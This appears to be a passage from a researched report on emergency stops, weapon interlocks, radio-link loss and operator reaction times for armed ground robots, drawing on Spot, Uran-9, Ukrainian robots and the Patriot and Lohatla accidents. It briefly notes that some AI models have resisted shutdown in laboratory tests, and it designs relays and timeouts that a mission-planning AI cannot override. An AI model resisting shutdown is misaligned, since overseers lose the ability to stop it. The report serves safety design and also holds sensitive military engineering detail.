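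That seems a reasonable trade-off for a small truck on a closed track. However, the relay interrupts the throttle command but leaves the motor's power connected, so a fault in the electronics between the relay and the motor could keep the wheels turning. The rear brake is controlled by the same throttle signal, so if the relay opens at 90 km/h, the truck presumably coasts unless the operator applies the front brake. The stop also depends on someone watching the vehicle. Clearpath Robotics, which makes uncrewed ground vehicles for industry, requires a trained operator to watch them at all times in autonomous mode and tells that operator to use a wireless emergency stop.

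An armed robot with this design would have a more serious gap, because all three layers act only on driving. If someone mounted a gun on an AutoRally truck and wired it to a separate battery, the gun would still work after an operator had pressed every stop button.

### Locking the joints instead

The Californian start-up Satyress took the opposite approach to Boston Dynamics with ThreeHalves, a remotely operated, centaur-shaped robot about 7 feet tall and weighing 240 pounds (109 kilograms). It is meant for forestry and disaster work with tools such as chainsaws. Compressed air holds back locking pins in all its joints, so if the air escapes, the pins engage and the robot freezes, according to *It’s Obviously Quite Over the Top*, an article for which The Debrief questioned the company.

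Satyress's robot has an emergency stop button on its stomach. The company also designed the air reservoirs so that a bystander could stop the robot by puncturing one, and its published graphics show this being done with a knife and a gun. The graphics had been online for more than a year before the robot went viral in July 2026. Asked why anyone would want this, a company representative told The Debrief that no software or control system "can be guaranteed to never have any kind of control issue".

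The representative has a point, because the locks work without software, electricity or a radio, and a leak has the same effect as a deliberate stop. Truck brakes use a similar principle, with air pressure holding off a spring. But locked joints have their own hazards. Boston Dynamics lets Spot's arm collapse because a stiff arm can flail or keep a falling robot from reaching a stable position. A ThreeHalves with a chainsaw attached might stay upright if it locked up while standing squarely on four feet, but it could topple over if it locked up in mid-stride.

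Nobody can test which happens, because the robot doesn't work yet. FOX Weather's *Meet Threehalves* reports that two people are developing it as a side project and that the founder described it as half-built. Satyress says any commercial version is more than two years away. Dezeen's *Satyress designs centaur-like robot to give workers “superpowers” for dangerous jobs* reports the founder's comment that police forces have already asked about using it.

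On a battlefield, the puncture feature would be a liability, because a single shell fragment could immobilise the robot in the middle of an attack and the enemy would know where to aim. Designers of armed robots have to decide how many things should be able to trigger a stop. Each additional one makes a malfunctioning robot easier to stop, but also makes it more likely that damage or an attack will stop a working one. Pins that lock the joints don't disable the weapon, so a chainsaw or gun at the end of a locked arm may still run.

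### Giving the weapon its own interlock

An *interlock* is a device that prevents a machine from doing something dangerous unless certain conditions hold. A microwave oven has one that cuts the power when the door opens. A weapon on a robot needs its own interlock because stopping the robot's drive motors may not affect the gun.

Boston Dynamics can promise that any command that cuts power to Spot also cuts power to its arm, because the two share a controller. CODiAQ's robot and weapon come from different companies. Engineers have to connect such systems and test the connection so that stopping the robot also stops the weapon from firing. An M2 Browning fires roughly 450 to 600 rounds a minute, so a Droid that has halted but can still fire could use up its 300 rounds in 30 to 40 seconds.

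Makers of armed robots publish far less about their firing circuits than Boston Dynamics does about Spot's motors, but the basic engineering is well established. On a remotely fired machine gun, an electrical actuator such as a solenoid usually works the trigger. In the *safe* state, the circuit to that actuator is open, and a good design also puts a mechanical block in the way of the trigger or firing pin. Arming the weapon withdraws the block and closes the circuit except for a final switch, which the operator closes to fire. The weapon should return to the safe state automatically whenever the robot starts up or detects a fault.

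The fire circuit needs its own wiring and relay. If it shared them with the drive motors, a short circuit in a damaged track motor might send current to the trigger. A separate relay also lets an operator make the gun safe and still drive the robot back to its crew. Before reloading the gun, the crew should be able to physically break the fire circuit by removing a key or plug, so that nobody 10 kilometres away can re-arm the gun by mistake. Boston Dynamics' *Spot User Guide*, which covers an unarmed robot, similarly lists a motor lockout before its instructions for lifting the robot.

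Making the firing circuit safe doesn't unload the gun. The M2 normally has a round in the chamber between bursts, and after prolonged firing the barrel's heat can set that round off without a trigger pull, so crews still have to keep clear of the muzzle. Unlike bullets and shotgun pellets, explosive 40 mm grenades usually have some extra protection, because their fuzes don't arm until the grenade has travelled some distance from the launcher.

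*Two-step firing* requires the operator to arm the weapon with one control and fire it with another, which is meant to prevent any single fault from firing it. Suppose, for illustration, that a fault produces a false "arm" command on one mission in 10,000, and another produces a false "fire" command equally often. If the faults are independent, both will occur on about one mission in 100 million, and they would also have to overlap in time to fire the weapon. But if both controls are buttons on the same tablet, one software bug could send both commands, and the risk might again be close to one in 10,000.

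Habit can also defeat two-step firing. An operator who expects an attack at any moment may arm the gun at the start of a shift and leave it armed all night, so that firing takes only one step. This isn't necessarily careless, because the extra second could matter to the soldiers behind the gun. A timer that returns the weapon to safe after a period of inactivity would help, but the operator might not notice the change until they needed to fire.

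### Letting go to stop

A *hold-to-run* control works only while someone holds it. Many lawnmowers have one, a bar on the handle that stops the blade when the user lets go. The trigger of a remotely operated gun can work the same way, so that the robot fires only while it keeps receiving a signal. A robot that instead uses separate commands to start and stop firing will continue the burst if the stop command is lost.

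Boston Dynamics recommends something close to this for Spot's movements. It advises developers to send short-lived commands and keep resending them, so that if the program sending them fails, the last command expires and the robot stops.

A hold-to-run switch matters more on an operator-supervised autonomous weapon, where software chooses the targets. The gun can engage targets only while a person holds the switch, so an operator who faints, leaves the desk or sees someone surrender stops the shooting by letting go. With only a stop button, the gun would keep engaging targets until someone noticed a problem and pressed it.

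People under stress sometimes clench their hands instead of letting go. For this reason, hand-held controllers for industrial robots often have a three-position switch. The robot can move only while the switch is held in the middle position, and either releasing it or squeezing it hard stops the robot. This switch would suit a gun, but not for a 12-hour watch, because operators who have to hold it all night will get tired and some will tape it in place. A hold-to-run control is best for short engagements, with the weapon made safe in between.

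When the gun is under separate control, an emergency stop for a legged armed robot can handle the weapon and the legs differently. The weapon can get the equivalent of a category 0 stop, since cutting the current to a trigger actuator doesn't make the robot fall. The robot can then halt and sit before its legs lose power. If it can't, the gun will already be safe when the robot collapses, which matters because no one can predict where the barrel will point. The cameras and radio should stay on throughout.

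### Keeping the mission planner out of the circuit

Mission-planning software works out where the robot should go and what it should do next. It is usually among the most complicated programs on board, and so among the most likely to crash, hang or do something its developers didn't expect. A stop command that has to pass through this software may fail when it is needed.

*Enabling Novel Mission Operations and Interactions with ROSA* (Royce, Kaufmann and colleagues, 2024) describes an AI agent from NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory that lets people operate robots, including a modified Spot, by typing or speaking ordinary sentences. The agent sends each request to a language model, which selects software tools to run and uses their results to determine the next step. In the paper's example, a request for a status report takes three tool calls and typically a few seconds. That's quick for a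 report, but if a stop command took three seconds, an M2 machine gun could fire more than 20 rounds before it stopped.

Reliability is a bigger problem than speed, which may well improve with newer models. ROSA's developers give the model written instructions about the robot and its limits, but Royce and colleagues found that these work more as heuristics than as definitive rules. Contradictory or ambiguous instructions sometimes led to unexpected behaviour. A military robot could easily be given contradictory instructions, such as to hold an intersection until relieved and to stop whenever the operator says so. ROSA has safeguards, including checks on the commands it issues, and nobody designed it as an emergency stop. But a developer who added "stop" to its list of tools would be relying on the model to interpret the request correctly every time.

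Some AI models have also resisted shutdown in laboratory tests, and a relay that the planner cannot control would work on them too.

AutoRally's software stop, called a runstop, is still worth having alongside the relay because any program that detects a problem can send one. But the runstop depends on the truck's onboard computer. If that computer freezes, the operator can still use the relay, which has a separate radio.

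The planner should receive a signal when a stop occurs, because otherwise it may keep issuing commands that take effect as soon as the power returns. It can also be allowed to request a stop, but it should not be able to clear one or arm the weapon. Only a person who has checked what is in front of the gun should be able to do either.

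## What happens when the radio link fails

A stop button 10 kilometres from a robot does nothing if its signal doesn't arrive. Engineers therefore program the robot to act by itself when it stops receiving signals from its operator. They have to decide how long the robot should wait before treating contact as lost, and what it should then do with its motors and gun.

### Heartbeats

An operator watching a quiet road may send no commands for minutes, so a robot can't detect a failed radio link just from a lack of commands. The operator's controller therefore sends a *heartbeat signal*, a short message repeated at fixed intervals, such as ten times a second. Each heartbeat resets a timer on the robot. If the timer reaches a limit called the *timeout*, the robot starts its *link-loss behaviour*, whatever its developers or operator programmed it to do without contact.

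A controller that has partly crashed might keep repeating the same message forever. To guard against this, Boston Dynamics' four-legged Spot replies to each check-in with a new number, and the device's next heartbeat resets the timer only if it returns that number with all its binary digits flipped. A correct reply shows that a working program is at the other end, but it doesn't identify the sender, since anyone who knows the rule can flip the digits. Several devices can also send heartbeats to the same robot, and the motors keep their power only while every device checks in on time. An operator and a safety officer could then each stop the robot, but it would also stop whenever either of their radios failed.

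Heartbeats can keep arriving long after the operator's video has frozen, and the robot will keep operating as though someone were supervising it. *SpaceX Starlink internet isn't fast enough for Ukraine's combat robots* reports that a satellite terminal on a Ukrainian ground robot may get as little as 10 megabits per second, which makes for poor video. Ten heartbeats a second of 100 bytes each would need less than a thousandth of that. One remedy would be to embed Spot's test number in the video, so that the controller could answer only if it was receiving current pictures.

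### How long to wait

A shorter timeout leaves less time for things to go wrong after the link fails. If a Droid TW 12.7 lost contact in the middle of a burst and its gun kept firing until the timeout, it would fire four or five more rounds with a half-second timeout and eight to ten with a one-second timeout. But radios routinely lose messages, and if the timeout is too short, these ordinary losses will stop the robot even though the link hasn't failed.

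Suppose the controller sends ten heartbeats a second, the radio loses each one independently with probability p, and the robot stops after k misses in a row. Call the average number of beats before a stop Eₖ. To reach k misses in a row, the robot first has to reach k − 1, which takes Eₖ₋₁ beats on average, and then wait one more beat. With probability p, that beat is also lost and the robot stops. Otherwise the count goes back to zero and the whole wait starts again. This gives

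Eₖ = Eₖ₋₁ + 1 + (1 − p)Eₖ, or Eₖ = (Eₖ₋₁ + 1) / p.

If each heartbeat has probability p of being lost and the robot stops after k misses in a row, the average wait before it stops is 1/p + 1/p² + … + 1/pᵏ beats, or (1 − pᵏ) / ((1 − p)pᵏ). If the radio loses one heartbeat in five and the robot stops after five misses in a row, the average wait is 5 + 25 + 125 + 625 + 3,125 = 3,905 beats, or about six and a half minutes at ten beats a second.

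| Timeout | Misses in a row | Average time between false stops, 20% loss | Average time between false stops, 50% loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 seconds | 5 | 6.5 minutes | 6 seconds |
| 1 second | 10 | 14 days | 3.4 minutes |
| 2 seconds | 20 | 378,000 years | 2.4 days |

In the model, an extra half-second at 20% loss means the operator re-arms the gun about twice a month instead of nine times an hour. But the model also produces a figure of 378,000 years, which is a reason to be suspicious of it.

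Heartbeat losses are not independent, because one loss makes the next much more likely. A robot that has driven behind a brick wall is still behind it a tenth of a second later, when the next heartbeat is due. Jamming, which drowns a radio signal in noise, also causes losses in a row. A jammer that transmits for one second in every five also blocks 20% of heartbeats, but it blocks ten in a row, so a one-second timeout trips within about five seconds instead of the 14 days calculated for independent losses. If the losses come in random runs that average one second, with the same 20% overall, the timeout trips about every 12 seconds.

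An average loss rate is therefore a poor predictor of how often a robot will stop. A buyer needs to measure how long outages last in the sort of place where the robot will fight.

### Outages in Syria

Russia's trial in Syria of the Uran-9, a tracked robot with a 30 mm cannon, produced some rare public figures on outages. A.P. Anisimov, a senior researcher at a Russian defence ministry institute, presented the results at a conference in St Petersburg in April 2018. According to Defence Blog's *Syrian combat trials expose flaws in Russia’s unmanned mini-tank*, operators lost control for up to a minute on 17 occasions, and for up to an hour and a half on two more. Among low-rise buildings, they could control the robot at only 300 to 500 metres on average, less than a fifth of the intended range of about 2,800 metres given by Task & Purpose.

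The American Foreign Policy Council repeats the same outage figures, but all three accounts depend on Anisimov's report, so they don't corroborate one another. The figures are still fairly credible, because a defence ministry researcher had little reason to exaggerate the failures of a Russian weapon. The accounts omit the total hours of operation, so nobody can calculate how often the link failed. Task & Purpose found it unclear what "loss of control" meant. The accounts also omit what the robot did during the outages and whether anyone was jamming it, though buildings alone may have blocked the signal.

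A one-minute outage is 600 missed heartbeats, and any sensible timeout for a gun would trigger before then. A robot that halted during one of the longest outages could have sat in a street for an hour and a half, where anyone could walk up to it. On a battlefield, a robot needs a better plan for long outages than waiting for the link to return.

### What the robot can do without contact

The table compares five common responses to a lost radio link. Designers can combine them, for example by having the robot make its weapon safe at once and then wait.

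| Behaviour | What it is good for | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Halt | Protects people and vehicles in the robot's path | The robot is stuck in the open, and its gun may still work |
| Safe the weapon | Prevents unsupervised fire, whether or not the robot moves | The troops relying on the gun lose it without warning |
| Retrace the route | Often restores contact, because the link worked there earlier | The route may have changed, and the enemy can follow the robot to its crew |
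| Wait | Suits short outages | The battery drains and someone may capture the robot |
| Carry on | Lets a supply robot cross a known dead zone | Nobody can call the robot back |

Boston Dynamics' *Keepalive Service* lets developers program a robot to respond to a lost link in stages. In its example, Spot records the loss after 10 seconds without a check-in and starts walking back after 15. It shuts off its motors after 25 seconds and its computers after 60. Any check-in resets the timer, so the robot has 10 seconds to regain contact by walking before its motors shut off.

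These times would be badly wrong for an armed robot. Ten seconds is too long to leave a gun live without supervision, since an M2 machine gun can fire 75 to 100 rounds in that time. Shutting everything down after a minute is too soon, because the Uran-9's link twice failed for longer than that. Separate timers for the gun and the motors would make more sense. The gun could become safe after a second, while the robot halted, waited for a minute or two and then drove back to the last place where the link was good.

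The US Department of Defense's *UxS Precepts 2021* (2023), a safety guide for uncrewed systems, recommends that a robot go into a safe state after an unexpected loss of contact lasting a set time, and that the controller alert the operator at once. In one example, a ground robot that loses its command signal drives itself to a preset withdrawal point at reduced speed, using sensors to avoid obstacles behind it. The guide also recommends that robots distinguish an unexpected loss from a planned one. For example, a robot that an operator has deliberately sent through a tunnel shouldn't turn back when it loses the signal.

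The guide defines a "safe state" as one with an acceptable level of risk for the situation. Under this definition, armed weapons are safe, "except to the enemy", when the system is engaging a target. A buyer who wants the gun turned off during an outage has to specify that.

Preset responses can also be wrong for the fault that triggers them. The guide describes an uncrewed boat that went into its preset safe state when its steering cable snapped, which left it spinning until it ran out of fuel. A remote shut-off switch could have prevented that, but the switch would not work on a robot that has lost its radio link.

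Restoring the link can also be dangerous, because the robot may receive an outdated command. Suppose an operator presses the fire button just as the link drops, and the radio stores the message and keeps trying to deliver it. If the command arrives 40 seconds later, different people may be on the road. The Department of Defense guide recommends limiting how long undelivered messages stay valid, and suggests considering a time limit for every command that affects safety. A good design would also keep the gun disarmed after reconnection until the operator has checked current video and rearmed it.

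### Halting for the enemy

An enemy jammer has an advantage over the operator of an armed ground robot because it is usually much closer to the robot. Over open ground, a radio signal's strength falls roughly with the square of the distance, so a jammer 1 kilometre from the robot needs only about a hundredth of the power of an operator's transmitter 10 kilometres away to produce an equally strong signal at the robot's antenna. Terrain, directional antennas and relays change these numbers.

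Jamming may also block commands to the robot but not the video coming back, because the robot's antenna is closer to the enemy than the operator's is. An operator might clearly see soldiers putting their hands up and still be unable to stop the gun. The timer that safes the weapon therefore has to be on the robot, where it will run out even if the operator's video still works.

If the robot halts whenever it loses contact, anyone with a strong enough jammer can halt it. If it retraces its route, they can make it leave the road it was guarding. Programming it to carry on prevents this, but then its own side can't recall it while the link is down. Making the robot wait longer before it responds to a lost link doesn't help much, because the enemy can keep jamming.

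The usual compromise is to let the robot move while the link is down but never fire. It can drive home or get behind cover, which makes the enemy less likely to capture it. Movement still carries some risk, since a tracked vehicle can run over a wounded soldier it doesn't detect, but a robot moving slowly with obstacle sensors is much less dangerous than one that is firing.

The compromise endangers the soldiers who depend on the gun. An attacker who knows about it will start jamming just before an assault, and the gun will stop firing when they need it most. Still, it seems the right rule for a gun that may be aimed at people, because without the link nobody can order it to stop if they surrender. Commanders who adopt the rule need another way to cover the position, such as soldiers or artillery, and shouldn't treat the robot as a complete replacement for a machine-gun crew.

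A less strict version lets the robot finish an attack on a target that a person chose before the link failed. The Department of Defense guide allows this, but says that such approvals should expire after a time that suits the mission, and that a robot with unexpected communication problems shouldn't choose new targets by itself. An approval to attack an empty armoured vehicle might reasonably last a minute, but a person can surrender in a couple of seconds, so an approval to attack a person would have to be so short that the rule would be almost the same as never firing. If approvals never expired, a robot waiting beside a road for its approved target would start to resemble a mine, and treaty rules already require some mines to become harmless after a set time.

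The Pentagon's 2012 directive on autonomy in weapons similarly said that semi-autonomous weapons on uncrewed platforms must not start selecting new targets by themselves when communications fail. The 2023 directive, reproduced with comments in *NOTEWORTHY* (Scharre 2023), no longer has that sentence. The change may matter less than it seems, because under the new text a weapon with any mode in which it is meant to choose its own targets doesn't count as merely semi-autonomous. A machine gun that started choosing human targets whenever someone jammed its radio link would therefore still need senior approval.

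### Keeping Ukrainian robots connected

Ukrainian crews have put most of their effort into maintaining the radio link. In Euromaidan Press' *Problem with Ukraine’s 25,000 combat robots isn’t hardware*, Serhii Beskrestnov, an adviser to the defence minister, calls communication "the most important and most difficult issue" for ground robots. Hills, buildings and tree lines block signals far more on the ground than in the air. Beskrestnov says a robot without a control channel either stops or enters an uncontrolled state. The second possibility is worrying because it suggests that some robots in service don't respond dependably when they lose the link.

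The biggest improvement came from Starlink, the satellite internet service run by SpaceX. Noone (2026) reports in *Armed robots are now battling on Ukraine's front line* that it has kept operators connected for far longer than ordinary radio, which is also easier to jam. Robert Tollast of the Royal United Services Institute, a British defence think tank, attributes this to Starlink's rapid switching between high-band frequencies. He says this made possible an attack near Dobropillya in which operators used three aerial drones and two ground robots with machine guns to kill a five-man Russian squad.

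In February 2026 Starlink blocked Russian forces from using its terminals. Euromaidan Press' *Russia's ground drones lost Starlink* reports that Russian soldiers then had to control their ground robots with handheld consoles, which brought the operators into the open. The report relies on a Ukrainian military outlet, so it may overstate Russia's difficulties, but one would expect soldiers to use short-range control without satellites.

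Ukrainian drone commanders and pilots told Reuters that Russia had installed jammers near towns and military sites, and that some could disrupt Starlink (South China Morning Post, *Russia deploys powerful jammers to disrupt Starlink in war against Ukraine’s drones*, 2026). According to Noone, Russia's current jamming systems are expensive and the size of a truck, and Ukrainian drone crews have repeatedly destroyed them. Russia is working with China on alternatives. A cheap, effective jammer would threaten every robot that depends on Starlink.

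The provider can also cut the link. On 14 October 2026 SpaceX restricted Ukrainian military accounts without warning and at the White House's request, according to Militarnyi's *Restrictions on Starlink* (2026). Drones began to lose their connections above 160 km/h. The next day the threshold fell to between 60 and 80 km/h, and a day later it rose again, according to Meduza's *How Ukraine’s military uses Starlink* (2026). A Droid has a top speed of 7 km/h, so such limits would not affect it directly. But a fast drone scouting for it could lose its connection, and a complete cut-off would disconnect the robot too.

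Crews therefore need backups. The Lowy Institute mentions ordinary radio and airborne relays, which are drones that carry a second radio and pass signals over hills and buildings. Airborne relays are exposed to enemy fire. The Ukrainian company Bravo Dynamics offers a ground-based alternative called Phantom 3.0, a mesh network in which several radios pass messages to one another. Khomenko reports in *Ukraine Unveils New Battlefield Internet That Keeps Ground Robots Online* that it is meant to keep robots connected under jamming.

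Some units combine fibre, Starlink and civilian 4G, and switch to the mobile network if the satellite link fails, according to Resilience Media. The backup works only while the mobile masts have power. Ukrainska Pravda's *Military mobile operator* (2026) notes that units then depend on commercial operators' base stations, and describes a Ukrainian plan for a separate military network. Central control of frequencies might also reduce jamming by one's own side. Resilience Media quotes a writer whose friend lost a drone to such jamming and had to pay $400 of a $500 monthly salary to replace it.

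Two links are much better than one if they fail for different reasons. If satellite and 4G were each down 5% of the time, independently, both would be down only 0.25% of the time. But one shell fragment can destroy both antennas, and both links may depend on the same battery. Switching between links also takes time. If it takes two seconds and the weapon has a one-second timeout, the weapon will go into its safe state at every switch, even though the operator could still reach the robot over the other link. Sending heartbeats over both links continuously would avoid this, and heartbeats are small enough to make it practical.

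A fibre-optic cable between operator and robot can't be jammed. But RAND's *Robots Just Captured a Russian Position in Ukraine* (2026) notes that the cable limits the robot's range, and that a blast, shrapnel or rough ground can sever it. A robot on a cable still needs a heartbeat and a link-loss behaviour. Once the cable breaks, the robot can't send a distress signal unless it also carries a radio.

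Onboard autonomy would let a robot return on its own when every link has failed. RAND says that ground robots increasingly have some autonomous functions, but so far mostly for specific tasks. Sensors for self-driving are getting cheaper, and Tollast expects Ukraine to solve the problem at scale. For now, according to Noone, even drones with the latest machine vision struggle to cross the churned-up ground between the two armies. Many robots that lose contact there can do little except stop and make their weapons safe, while their crews try to restore the link before Russian drones find the robots.

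## Whether a human can intervene in time

Even when the radio link works, a robot keeps moving and firing while its operator reacts. The delay starts when something changes in front of the gun, such as a soldier raising both hands, and ends when the gun stops firing. Whether a person can really supervise an autonomous weapon depends on how much damage the weapon can do during that delay.

### Three and a half seconds

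Suppose an operator is watching live video from a four-legged robot firing a rifle at 700 rounds a minute when a person in view raises their hands. The operator takes 1.0 second to notice the hands, 1.5 seconds to decide that they mean surrender and 0.5 seconds to press the stop control. The command takes 0.3 seconds to reach the robot, which takes 0.2 seconds to cut off the gun. The gun stops 3.5 seconds after the hands go up. These figures are illustrative, though the 0.2 seconds matches the response time that Boston Dynamics gives for Spot's emergency stop.

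| Stage | Time taken | Total so far | Distance at 3 m/s | Rounds at 700 a minute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noticing | 1.0 s | 1.0 s | 3.0 m | 12 |
| Deciding | 1.5 s | 2.5 s | 7.5 m | 29 |
| Pressing | 0.5 s | 3.0 s | 9.0 m | 35 |
| Transmission | 0.3 s | 3.3 s | 9.9 m | 38 |
| Mechanical stopping | 0.2 s | 3.5 s | 10.5 m | 41 |

A Vision 60 at top speed would cover 10.5 metres in that time, and the rifle could fire about 41 rounds if it had them. A 30-round magazine would be empty after about 2.6 seconds, just after the operator had decided to stop but before they had pressed anything.

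Better electronics would barely help, because transmission and mechanical stopping together take only half a second, enough time for about six rounds. The human operator takes the other three seconds, and will notice the problem even later if a poor link delays the video.

Changing what the gun does between commands helps much more. If the robot fires one shot for each command, the operator can stop it by not pressing again. An operator firing about once a second might fire two or three more rounds before deciding that the soldier was surrendering. One who checked the picture before every press would fire at most the shot already on its way. However, single shots may not hold off a group rushing the position. An operator could also tap the control quickly without looking, which is the reflexive button-pressing that the US delegation warned about at the UN.

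Whether 3.5 seconds is too long also depends on the job. Soldiers walking towards a Droid TW 12.7 from 200 metres away need more than two minutes to reach it, so its operator has time to study them before the first shot. When the targets are people on foot, an operator can therefore usually prevent a burst, but can rarely stop it partway through. A drone diving at 30 metres a second from 150 metres away, by contrast, arrives in five seconds.

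### A minute to decide

In March 2003, a US Army crew had about a minute to decide whether to fire a Patriot air-defence missile, and still shot down a friendly aircraft. A British Tornado was descending towards its base in Kuwait when the Patriot software mistook its flight path for that of an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar. The crew's screen showed a missile coming straight at them. The battery sent a radio query that friendly aircraft answer automatically, but got no reply, probably because the Tornado's transponder had lost power without the two airmen aboard knowing. The Patriot crew fired and killed them both.

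The British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004) lists several causes. The software's criteria for anti-radiation missiles were very broad because they covered missiles worldwide, not just the ones Iraq was likely to have. The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew had a poor picture of the surrounding airspace. The Army had also trained them to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. If the crew had waited, the software would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed.

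US Central Command concluded that the crew fired in "perceived self-defense" and within their rules, according to *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004). The British board didn't dispute that the crew had followed the rules, but thought the rules themselves were partly to blame.

Patriot missiles also destroyed a US Navy F/A-18, which the system had mistaken for a ballistic missile, and killed its pilot. In a news report reposted by the AI Incident Database, Thomas E. Ricks wrote that military investigators traced the shooting to operators at two Patriot batteries. Hawley (2007), in *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot*, a study for the Army Research Laboratory, warned against blaming operators too much. Tests had already shown that the software sometimes misclassified aircraft, but developers hadn't fully fixed the problem and crews' training didn't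 cover it. Increasing automation had turned Patriot's operators into supervisors, but nobody paid much attention to what that job required or whether people could do it.

Two of the 11 engagements by US Patriot units hit friendly aircraft, a rate of 18%. But coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties in the same 30 days, so Patriot shot down a friendly aircraft only about once in every 20,000 sorties. The system also did well at the job it was designed for. The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Pentagon, found that Patriot engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas it was defending, with eight confirmed successes and one probable one.

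The same arithmetic applies to a robot guarding a road that civilians use. If 4,000 civilians pass for every enemy soldier, software that mistakes one civilian in a thousand for a soldier will flag four civilians for each soldier. Most of its alarms would be false, even though its accuracy in tests could sound excellent.

An extra minute is of limited use if the operator's only evidence comes from the software that made the mistake. A robot's operator has an advantage over a radar operator because live video usually shows more about a person than a radar symbol shows about an aircraft. Much of that advantage disappears in fog, or when a distant figure is a few bright pixels on a thermal imager.

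### A burst too short to stop

On 12 October 2007, an Oerlikon anti-aircraft gun killed nine South African soldiers and injured 15 during training at Lohatla. The crewed, twin-barrelled 35 mm gun was one of eight standing 20 metres apart. The crews were using manual mode, in which they aim at a target and clamp the barrel in position. The gun at the right-hand end jammed, and technicians repaired it. When it resumed firing, it swung all the way to the left and fired 15 to 20 rounds from one barrel along the line of guns, according to the defence minister's statement to parliament, *M Lekota on accident during operation Seboka* (Lekota, 2007).

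Accounts differ on how long the burst lasted. The official text of the statement puts it at under a second, while Mail & Guardian's *Lohatla gun tragedy followed technical repairs* (2007) reports the minister as saying one-eighth of a second. A burst that short would mean a firing rate of at least 7,200 rounds a minute, which isn't plausible for one barrel of such a gun. *Software acquitted* (Engelbrecht, 2008) reports eight shells in two seconds. By any of these accounts, the burst would have ended before an operator who needed 3.5 seconds could stop it. Mail & Guardian's early report *Female officer tried to stop deadly cannon* (2007) describes an officer trying to stop the gun as it emptied its magazines, but this conflicts with the minister's later description of one short burst.

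The army's board of inquiry blamed a mechanical failure, a broken connection between the gun's drive selector and the gearbox that turns the gun. Semono (2008), in *Lekota*, reports that 10 of the army's 48 guns of this type had sheared pins. The minister said the manufacturer had not told South Africa about a similar failure in another country. The board and the police ruled out a software fault and negligence. But Richard Young, a defence IT executive, told Engelbrecht there must have been negligence. Young thought the crew had been working without end-stops, which would have kept the gun within a set arc and cut its power if it started to move outside that arc.

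The Patriot shootings are relevant to any robot whose software labels targets for a human supervisor, and the Oerlikon accident to any powered turret, including one that a person aims and fires. A Droid's turret could break in a similar way, which would most endanger the crew reloading it or troops nearby. Neither the Patriot nor the Oerlikon was a mobile robot, so the accidents don't show how a walking machine falls or how an operator copes with a bad radio link.

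### What happened to SWORDS

The US Army sent three armed robots, called SWORDS, to Iraq in 2007. Each was a small tracked vehicle with an M249 light machine gun, which a soldier controlled through a terminal. The popular story that the Army withdrew them after they turned their guns on their own side is mostly wrong.

A 2008 Popular Mechanics article said the Army had pulled its armed SWORDS robots out of Iraq after a gun moved without a command. Danger Room's *Armed Robots Still in Iraq, But Grounded (Updated)* (2008) reported that Kevin Fahey, the Army official quoted in the article, said SWORDS was still deployed. A spokesperson for the manufacturer, Foster-Miller, called the story an urban legend. She said there had been three uncommanded movements, all before the robot passed its safety certification in 2006. A loose wire caused one and a broken solder joint another. In the third case,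 testers left the robot running on a 45-degree slope for two and a half hours until its motor overheated. The robot shut the motor off to protect it and slid back down the hill, which can happen whenever a stop cuts a robot's power on a slope.

Army officials were more worried than the manufacturer. Magnuson reported in *Armed robots sidelined in Iraqi fight* that Fahey told a robotics conference the turret had moved by itself, though the gun had never fired by itself, and that "everybody lost confidence in it". Years later, Magnuson wrote in *Unpacking the idea of armed ground robots* that the chassis, not the gun, had moved in front of senior officers shortly before deployment. That timing is hard to reconcile with the manufacturer's dates. It isn't clear which part moved, or when, but none of these accounts describes a SWORDS robot shooting at anyone without an order.

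In Iraq, commanders kept the robots in fixed positions behind sandbags. This was crude, but it stopped a robot from driving somewhere unexpected even if nobody reacted in time. A Foster-Miller executive complained that they might as well have put the gun on a tripod. AFCEA's *Armed Ground Robots Prepare for Action* recounts that Lieutenant Colonel Matt England, who wrote Army requirements for ground robots, had opposed sending them because he doubted their mechanical reliability and nobody knew how to use them. The Army had a requirement for 80 more but never got them.

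### Trusting the machine too much

*Automation bias* is the tendency to accept a machine's advice too readily. It can make an operator approve a bad target, or miss a real problem because no alarm sounded. In either case, the operator may have plenty of time to intervene but see no reason to.

Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024), in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, ran two simulated drone-strike experiments, with 135 and 423 participants. Participants saw eight images for 650 milliseconds each, with a symbol marking each place as holding enemies or civilians. One image then reappeared without its symbol, and participants had to remember whether it had been marked as enemy or civilian. A robot agreed or disagreed with their answer at random. They could then change their answer and decide whether to launch a missile.

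When the robot disagreed, participants changed their identification 58% of the time in the first experiment and 67% in the second, even though the robot had told them it could make mistakes. Their accuracy in those cases dropped from 72% to 54% in the first experiment and from 65% to 41% in the second. A robot that looked and talked like a person was only slightly more persuasive than a plain machine that displayed its answer in a text box, so making the interface plainer probably wouldn't solve the problem.

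The design of the experiments made these alarming numbers likely. Participants were on average only about 55% confident in their first answers, and in the second experiment they rated the robot as better at the task than themselves, so changing their minds was fairly reasonable. They weren't soldiers, they couldn't look again for more evidence, and nobody's life was at stake. Holbrook and colleagues say the task wasn't meant to model how the military identifies targets.

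Military training may help. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) compared 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, with 702 university-educated civilians aged 25 or under from nine countries. Each person had 7 or 10 seconds to identify each of 10 aircraft as friendly or hostile from the shape of its wings and tail. They then received advice they believed came from either an AI or a human analyst, and could change their answer.

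The cadets changed their answers a little over half as often as the civilians. The paper's summary table gives rates of 14% and 23% and its text gives 6.5% and 11.6%, but the ratio is similar. The cadets also paid more attention to how well tested the adviser was. They switched 8.5% of the time when told that it had been extensively tested and trained, and 4.6% when told that it was still being tested. Whether the adviser was an AI or a person made little difference.

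Kahn and colleagues think the cadets' education may explain this. A simpler explanation is that the cadets were better at recognising aircraft. They got 77% right when practising, against 52% for the civilians, so they had less reason to accept correction. The cadets also took the test in 2025, three years after the civilians, when AI tools had become much more familiar. Switching less often isn't necessarily better, since some of the advice was correct. Kahn and colleagues give the example of the USS Vincennes, whose crew shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988 after rejecting their combat system's correct identification of it as civilian.

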